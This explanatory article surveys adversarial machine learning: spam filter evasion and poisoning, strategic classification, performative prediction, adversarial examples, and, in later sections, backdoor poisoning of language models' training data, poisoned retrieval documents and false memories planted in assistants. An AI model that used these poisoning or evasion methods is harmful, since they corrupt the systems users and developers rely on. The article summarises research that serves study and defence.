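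The spammer uses the solution that takes the fewest points if it takes fewer than the 20 that delivery is worth. Otherwise they send the message unchanged. Finding that solution is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, rounding the scores to a fixed step makes the problem manageable. If every added word takes the same number of points, the spammer can simply add the best words first.

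The filter's operator can solve the same problem and use the answer. When a message *x′* arrives, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into *x′*:

P(*x′* | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x′*

The filter then compares this new probability with the usual threshold. A message just below the old threshold that contains several good words becomes suspicious, because the disguises that take the least effort end up there. A message above the old threshold can become less suspicious if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a spammer probably would have done so.

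Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when the penalty for blocking good mail was 10.

| What the spammer may do | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
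| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The plain filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add words, while the adversary-aware filter did about as well as the plain one had on unaltered mail. The adversary-aware filter also blocked no legitimate messages in that test, while the plain filter blocked two.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knows every weight in the naive Bayes filter. The spammer also believes the operator is still using that filter, so the test did not include an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that real players would not know each other's parameters, but thought they could roughly guess them.

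They also let the game continue for several rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the operator responded. When the spammer could add words, the two sides never settled, and the operator's payoff alternated between two values. The good words of one round appeared in so much spam that they stopped being good words. The spammer then dropped them, and once they disappeared from spam they became good words again. The spammer's model in each round learned only from the latest messages, which may explain part of the oscillation. A filter that also learned from older spam might take longer to treat those words as good again.

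### Finding a disguise by trial and error

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) examined what an adversary without this knowledge can learn by sending test inputs, or queries. They named this problem *adversarial classifier reverse engineering*, or ACRE. The adversary starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. They also have an ideal input, such as the spam message that sells best, and any change to it makes it less useful to them. They try to find the most useful input that passes, which they may be able to do without learning the whole classifier.

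A type of classifier is *ACRE learnable* if the adversary can always succeed with a number of queries that grows polynomially rather than exponentially, for instance with the square of the number of features. Lowd and Meek proved results of this kind for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters are both linear classifiers.

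Suppose first that the adversary can vary each feature continuously. As in the good-word attack, the adversary finds an input close to the classifier's boundary. They then vary each feature separately and measure how far it has to move to flip the decision, which reveals its weight relative to the others. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the adversary can get as close to that minimum cost as they like.

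Words are harder to analyse because they are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. An adversary can still find a good disguise if every change counts equally. The adversary starts with the legitimate message and lists the changes that would turn the ideal spam into it. They undo any change that isn't needed to pass the filter, then look for pairs of changes that they can replace with a single new one. When they can do neither, the list is at most twice as long as the shortest one that works.

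Lowd and Meek ran this method 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using filters trained on the Hotmail messages from their good-word experiments. The medians were as follows:

| Filter | Words available to the spammer | Changes needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
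| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the disguises changed the message at most 17% more than necessary, and the worst changed it 50% more. The medians leave out runs in which the method could not start because swapping words in the message body did not change the decision. This happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy.

Limiting queries makes it harder to disguise spam but not impossible, since a spammer can find some good words without any queries. In these experiments, spammers who used about a tenth as many queries needed 11 more changes against naive Bayes and only two more against maximum entropy. Limits are more useful where each query is expensive, as at the refund desk. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an adversary learns about a filter remains useful after the filter is retrained.

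A more complicated boundary is not necessarily safer. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to classifiers whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. Its algorithms also find nearly the smallest change that gets an input past the classifier, using polynomially many queries and without mapping the boundary.

### When the applicants may be honest

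Unlike a spam filter's operator, who never wants the spammer to succeed, a lender wants to accept many of the applicants who try to improve their scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant sees it and may then change their features at a cost. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant's original features.

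Hardt and colleagues open with an example about school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If a school used this number to choose pupils, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. They argue that keeping the rule secret would not solve the problem for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

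Contestant changes their features only if acceptance is worth more than the cheapest change that achieves it. Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose true score is at least 600. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and it costs $5 to fake one point. Applicants will then fake up to 200/5 = 40 points. If the lender sets the threshold at 600, everyone with a true score between 560 and 600 fakes their way in. The lender can correct for this by raising the threshold by the same amount:

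new threshold = 600 + 200/5 = 640

An applicant with a true score of 590 would now need 50 more points, which would cost $250, so they don't try. An applicant at 610 pays $150 for 30 points and gets the loan. An applicant at exactly 600 breaks even, and the example assumes they go ahead. The lender accepts the same people it would have accepted if nobody could fake anything.

Real decisions use several features, and some are easier to fake than others. If the cost of raising each feature is linear, the best rule weights the features by how much they cost to raise rather than by how well they predict the outcome. The lender then only has to find the right threshold for the weighted total, which it can do quickly using past cases. The same method works for a broader class of costs that Hardt and colleagues call *separable*. The cost of a move is separable if it equals a number that depends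 only on the new position minus a number that depends only on the old one, or zero if the difference is negative.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words in a review, but would lose revenue if they removed a link or a phone number. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and these assumptions were partly wrong. They simulated the spammers' responses with a formula for how hard or expensive each change would be. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates errors in that formula, but not that real spammers would behave this way.

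### How hard is it to find the best rule?

The threshold shift works because the costs are simple. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, even when the lender already knows which applicants deserve a loan. A lender might settle for a rule that no small change would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, in general, no algorithm can find such a rule in polynomial time unless P = PLS. That equality would make a large family of local search problems easy, and few computer scientists expect it to hold.

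Gaming can also affect how many past cases the lender needs to learn a good rule. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the lender can find a nearly optimal rule from a finite number of cases. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that gaming can turn a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1 into one with an infinite VC dimension, even if applicants have a single score and can only move it a fixed distance.

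A small version of their construction shows how. It has eight rules, one for each group that can be picked from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, including the empty group. The rule for the group {1, 3} accepts only the scores 1.101 and 3.101, while the rule for {1, 2} accepts only 1.11 and 2.11. The digits after the decimal point identify the group, so no two rules accept the same score. The rules therefore can't sort even two scores in every possible way, since that would require one rule that accepts both scores and another that accepts only the first. But if applicants can move their scores by up to a third of a point, an applicant at 1.333 can reach an accepted score under every rule whose group contains 1, and under no other rule. The same is true of applicants at 2.333 and 3.333 for the numbers 2 and 3. The eight rules then accept every possible combination of these three applicants. With more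 numbers, the same construction works for any number of applicants.

Few lenders would use rules like these. Filmus and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if both the rules and the possible moves can be described using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers linear rules, many decision trees and common neural networks. Gaming therefore doesn't make ordinary scoring rules unlearnable, though a lender may need more examples and may still find the best rule too hard to compute.

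### What the higher threshold costs honest people

In the lending example, nobody with a true score of 600 or more had to fake anything when the threshold was 600. At 640, everyone between 600 and 640 has to pay for points that they would not have needed if others hadn't cheated. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the *social burden* and define it as the average cost that a qualified person must pay to be accepted:

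social burden = E[cheapest change that leads to acceptance | the person is qualified]

If four qualified applicants have true scores of 600, 620, 640 and 660, the lower threshold costs them nothing. The higher one costs the first applicant $200, the second $100 and the other two nothing, an average of $75 each.

Milli and colleagues prove that, under a broad set of assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their inputs, any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the lender's original rule also imposes a larger burden. They argue that institutions should usually choose a threshold between the two extremes. An aid organisation that assesses disaster victims, for example, can't ignore false claims, but the people it wants to help may be the least able to produce extra proof.

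The burden also differs between groups. Suppose some applicants pay $10 per point instead of $5, perhaps because they have less money or worse information. They can afford only 20 points, so the threshold of 640 shuts out qualified applicants with true scores between 600 and 620. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never narrows the gap in burden between two groups, and generally widens it, when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's and qualified people in both groups have the same features.

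Groups can also differ in their scores. Milli and colleagues found in 301,536 American credit scores that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the threshold increased the burden on creditworthy black borrowers faster than on creditworthy white ones. The scores and repayments were real, but the data did not include the cost of raising a score, so the researchers assumed one. The direction of the result holds for any positive cost per point, but its size depends on the cost assumed.

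### Faking a score and earning it

All the examples so far assume that changing a score doesn't change the person. This is true of unread books, but a student who studies harder before an exam may become a better student. An applicant with a score of 570 might reach 600 by hiding a debt or by paying it off. The lender sees 600 either way, but only the applicant who paid off the debt has become a better risk. If most applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, a threshold of 640 would refuse people who have earned a loan. Milli and colleagues accept that the burden they describe may be worth imposing where it encourages real improvement.

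A lender can't assume that a method designed for applicants who game the rule will also work for applicants who can improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a condition sufficient for learning under gaming is not sufficient when people can improve. Improvement can still reduce error, because accepting an applicant who became qualified while trying to reach the threshold is not a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the error is much lower than under pure gaming.

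*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives a more positive result for linear rules. In its model, qualified people stay qualified, and unqualified people who change their features may become qualified with some probability. A learner can find a nearly optimal linear rule from a finite number of examples if it has access to the true probability of a good outcome for every set of features. A real lender doesn't have these probabilities. To get them, the lender would have to find out whether people who raised their scores repaid at the same rate as people who had those scores all along.

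### Predictions that change the outcome

A decision can also change what happens to people who don't try to influence it. A bank that considers a customer risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions affect the data on which they are later judged. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the data change because applicants respond to the rule. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference in method is that models of strategic classification start from what each person wants and how hard it is for them to change their inputs, while performative prediction assumes only that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model. A bank can therefore use the theory without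 knowing how hard it is for applicants to fake a higher score.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Suppose a bank's customers default at a rate of 5% plus half the rate the bank predicts. The bank starts by predicting 5% and observes 7.5%. It retrains, predicts 7.5% and observes 8.75%. With more rounds, the prediction approaches 10%, where it matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable* point. They give conditions under which retraining reaches one, and the most important is that the data must not respond too strongly to the model. If the default rate rose by 1.2 points for every point of predicted risk, the same bank would observe 11%, then 18.2%, then 26.8%, and the prediction error would grow with each retraining. In other cases the model never settles, as *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative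 Prediction* (2024) warns and Dalvi's example of a spammer and a filter had already demonstrated.

A stable prediction may still be a poor one. Suppose we measure the bank's error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where a default is 1 and a repayment is 0. At the stable point of 10%, the error is 0.09. If the bank predicted 0% for everyone, only 5% would default and the error would be 0.05. The 0% prediction is wrong, but its error is lower because it leads to fewer defaults, and outcomes are easier to predict when almost everyone repays. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable points arrive at the worst possible model by this kind of measure.

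The bank might not notice that its own interest rates caused half of the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can agree closely with the outcomes they bring about even when the model has the largest possible error. An auditor who compared the predicted and actual default rates at the stable point would find that both were 10%. To discover the effect of its interest rates, the bank would have to charge some customers less and see how many repaid.

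## How can an attacker corrupt what a system learns?

A spam filter has to retrain often to keep up with spammers' new words, but spammers write much of the mail it retrains on, so they have some influence over what it learns. In a poisoning attack, which the Berkeley group calls a causative attack, the attacker uses this influence to change the filter itself.

Nelson and colleagues studied an organisation that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail of all its staff. They assumed that an attacker could get some messages into the training data, which they called the *contamination assumption*. This assumption is easy to satisfy. If the organisation trains on all its mail, the attacker only has to send some. If employees label the training mail by hand, they will correctly mark the attacker's messages as spam, which is what the attacker wants. Training only on the filter's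 mistakes gives the attacker less access, but they may still be able to write messages that the filter misclassifies.

### How SpamBayes learns that a word is bad

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the training data contain *N*ₛ spam messages and *N*ₕ legitimate ones, and that *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*) of these contain the word *w*. The raw score is

P(*w*) = *N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) / [*N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ*N*ₕ(*w*)]

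If there is as much spam as legitimate mail, this is simply the fraction of messages containing the word that are spam. A word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, so SpamBayes mixes the raw score with a preset value *x*:

*f*(*w*) = [*s* / (*s* + *N*(*w*))] *x* + [*N*(*w*) / (*s* + *N*(*w*))] P(*w*)

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* determines how many such messages it takes to outweigh *x*. The filter judges a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6.

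Suppose an organisation trains its spam filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "quarterly" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 2/22, or 0.09, which is good evidence of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages containing the word. After retraining, 103 of 5,101 spam messages contain "quarterly", and its raw score is 0.83. A word that first appeared in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones would start with the same raw score, but the same attack would raise it only to 0.37. The attacker therefore has the most influence over words that legitimate senders rarely use.

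### The dictionary attack

Each word's score is independent of the others, so adding words to an attack message doesn't weaken its effect on the words already there. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would ideally include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this by putting a whole dictionary in each message.

They tested the attack on the TREC 2005 collection, 92,189 messages that combine mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. The main experiment used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

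The Usenet version of the attack used 101 messages, about 1% of the training data, to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that a filter this inaccurate would be useless to most users. Users would see the spammer's advertisements whether they turned the filter off or kept it and searched the spam folder for missing mail.

The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. At 1%, the attacker would have supplied roughly three-quarters of the words. A limit on message length would stop this version of the attack. The attacker could spread the dictionary over shorter messages, but each word would then appear in fewer of them and its score would rise less. Nelson and colleagues thought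 attackers could adapt to checks on message size, but they didn't test this.

### Hiding a rival's bid

An attacker who wants to block one particular message can use a much shorter list. Nelson and colleagues call this a *focused attack*. In their hypothetical example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. A filter trained on this spam is more likely to block the real bid.

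Researchers tested the attack on 20 legitimate target messages, using a spam filter trained on 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed its classification in 60% of cases. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

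A focused attack is also harder to notice than a dictionary attack, which disrupts everyone's mail. It can block a competitor's bid without affecting other mail, and a customer who never receives the bid may assume that the competitor didn't send one.

### Testing each message, or moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, *Reject On Negative Impact*, tests each new message's effect on the filter before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one filter on 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the new one, then compares them on 50 other messages. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. The most damaging ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. A cutoff between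 these values caught every attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

The defence failed against focused attacks. A focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the harm may not show up in a test on old mail. A defender who guessed which message was at risk could add a similar one to the test, but the attacker only has to choose one the defender didn't think of.

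The second defence moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher even when the old thresholds no longer separate the two. The defender trains the filter on half the data and uses its scores on the other half to set new thresholds. In a preliminary test, the filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data, so users would have to sort out most of the spam themselves.

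### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Developers of language models face a larger version of this problem because they train on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. They first *pretrain* a model on this text, then *post-train* it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

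Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the phrase, then random text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some with different amounts of clean text.

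Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by *perplexity*, which is higher when the words in a model's output are less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger phrase meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text.

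They found similar results when they poisoned post-training data. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

However, adding clean data may make a backdoor easier to plant. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a Gemma model had to learn to answer in German only when addressing someone called Michael. This took about 50,000 poisoned examples when the training set contained nothing else. When 97,500 clean examples were mixed in, 2,500 poisoned ones produced the behaviour 92% of the time, though this was a single run. In experiments with a different model, the minimum number of poisoned examples also appeared to depend on how many examples the model processed at once. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one backdoor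 and one training method, and others may require a quite different number.

Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoor would survive a commercial model's post-training. A similar backdoor gradually weakened when they trained the models on more clean text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, which a real attacker can't do. Anthropic considers getting documents into the data the attacker's main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.

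### Getting into the data and surviving post-training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of getting in through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those also survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying these gives

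0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. That is too many to do by hand, but Graf and colleagues think it is feasible with automated commenting. They didn't post anything on real sites, so the estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters that might remove the comments first.

Some other datasets are easier to reach because they are published only as lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an address on the list and change what developers download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, at about $60.

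Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training on clean data. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command when certain text appeared. The poison was 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in the agent's work, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string that the attacker would have to plant. The attack still worked occasionally with only 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens. Tests of the agent's ordinary abilities showed no sign of the backdoor.

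Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias after post-training, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because post-training weakens a general bias, which can affect many answers, more than a rule that applies only after a trigger absent from the clean data. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

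### Poisoned reference documents

An attacker can also corrupt the documents that a trained model searches. Many systems answer a question by searching a collection, such as a company's manuals, and adding the best matches to the model's input. The search selects only a few documents, so the attacker's documents only need to rank above the honest ones for one question, even if the honest ones far outnumber them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with just five planted documents per question.

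### False memories

Some assistants save facts about their users and bring them up in later conversations. Instructions planted in a document normally affect an assistant only while it is working with that document, but if the assistant saves them as a memory, they can affect what it does weeks later. Companies already try to exploit this with "Summarize with AI" buttons that carry hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This count does not measure how often the method works.

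In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often the attack could work, using 700 combinations of a realistic document and a false memory, such as an invented preference for a brand or a false rule about where to upload the user's files. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must save the memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. The researchers tested the later steps separately by placing false memories in the store themselves. The table shows results for assistants that manage their own memory when saving. The last column counts only cases in which the assistant had retrieved the memory during a related task.

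| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false rule for actions | Acted on a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false rule for actions to its memory, but it followed most of those it retrieved. An assistant that is careful about what it saves may still trust what is already there.

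When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related tasks for actions. It succeeded at most 5% of the time when the later request was unrelated to the false memory. They also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the false memory in 24 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed overall, because the 25 were chosen from attacks that had already worked.

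Warnings in the assistant's instructions helped some models much more than others. The best warning cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but an adaptive attack brought it back up to 64.6%. The same warning kept Claude and Gemini at zero against both attacks.

Many experiments make the attack easier by starting with an empty or nearly empty memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier attack, whose reported success rates of above 70% came from largely idealised conditions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested fuller memories in five different memory systems. They added one poisoned passage to something an agent read, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the poison affected between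 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, though in the worst system it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. Harmless memories help protect the agent because the system may retrieve them instead of the false one, whereas extra clean data did little to protect the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Yang and colleagues also found that false memories could spread. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, and that record can later look like an established practice. Deleting the original entry would leave these records in place, so whoever cleans up the memory also has to find everything the agent wrote after reading that entry.

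## Why do accurate classifiers fail on slightly altered inputs?

An attacker who can't reach a system's training data or memory can still attack it through its inputs, as spammers did by adding good words. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied were easy to analyse because they only added up weights. Many programs that classify images, speech or files are now *neural networks*, which pass each input through several layers of simple calculations and can learn far more complicated rules. In 2013, two groups of researchers showed that neural networks are also easy to fool, sometimes with changes too small for a person to see.

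### Malicious documents and ostriches

Both groups relied on the *gradient*, which shows how much a classifier's output would change if each input value rose slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a network's parameters and reduce its mistakes, but an attacker can also use them to alter the input in ways that cause more mistakes.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2013) tested attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that name the parts of a file. The attacker could only add keywords, because adding a part is easy but removing one can break the file. A linear detector caught nearly all unaltered malicious files while blocking only 0.5% of legitimate ones, but adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade it. An attacker who didn't have a copy of the detector did almost as well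 by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* that makes a classifier *f* give an image *x* a chosen wrong label:

minimise the size of *r*, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = wrong label

Whether an altered input fools a classifier depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. The 2013 paper "Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a varied set of photographs altered so slightly that they looked the same as the originals, yet AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The paper called such images "adversarial examples". It also describes handwritten digits altered until a network got all of them wrong, which took an average change of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.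 Random noise about 16 times as strong left the digits barely readable, but 51% of them still got the right label.

### Many small changes add up

Researchers first suspected that the complexity of neural networks was to blame. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that simple addition is enough. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the *n* inputs to a linear classifier by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score. If the average size of a weight is *m*, then

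change in score = ε × *m* × *n*

With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and a shift of 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. If the score starts at +3 on the log-odds scale, the classifier is 95% confident. The attack lowers the score to −2 and the confidence to 12%. If the attacker shifted each input up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of similar size, the score would typically move by only about 0.05, and the confidence would stay at about 95%.

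Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They tested whether this makes networks vulnerable using the *fast gradient sign method*, which calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. A shift of 0.25 leaves handwritten digits readable, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In one published example, a shift of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, fooled a large photograph classifier.

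The success of such a crude attack is good evidence for the linear explanation, but the strict version of that explanation is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks do not behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and that they are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear explanation also doesn't explain why training produces so many weights that an attacker can exploit together.

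### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain faint patterns that predict the right label. Developers train networks to be accurate, so the networks use any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

Suppose the label *y* is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and a feature *f* measures some pattern in the image *x*. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if it tends to agree with the label:

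E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

The feature is also *robust* if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A dog's ears are a robust feature because a tiny change to the pixels can't remove them. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs may be useful to a classifier without being robust.

To test this, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph slightly so that an existing network gave it a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that was obviously a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal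 training and 10% for guessing.

In a harder version, all the images in a category received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would get ordinary photographs wrong, but the new network was right 43.7% of the time. It must have learned something about real cats from the tiny changes that had made the first network classify dogs as cats. In a separate experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so the training method alone can't explain the vulnerability.

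This account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also found support for a link with visible features. Averaging the changes computed for several networks revealed the shape of a frog in one case.

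The two explanations are compatible. The linear account describes how small changes combine, and the account based on fragile patterns gives a reason the network is sensitive to them.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Adversarial examples often *transfer*, meaning an input altered to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured this with networks trained on handwritten digits. Examples that always fooled one network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither network.

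Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to fragile patterns that the models share. They trained five types of network on the deliberately mislabelled photographs, and the types that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another network. Some changes also transfer between images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most photographs it is added to. The same pattern also works on other networks.

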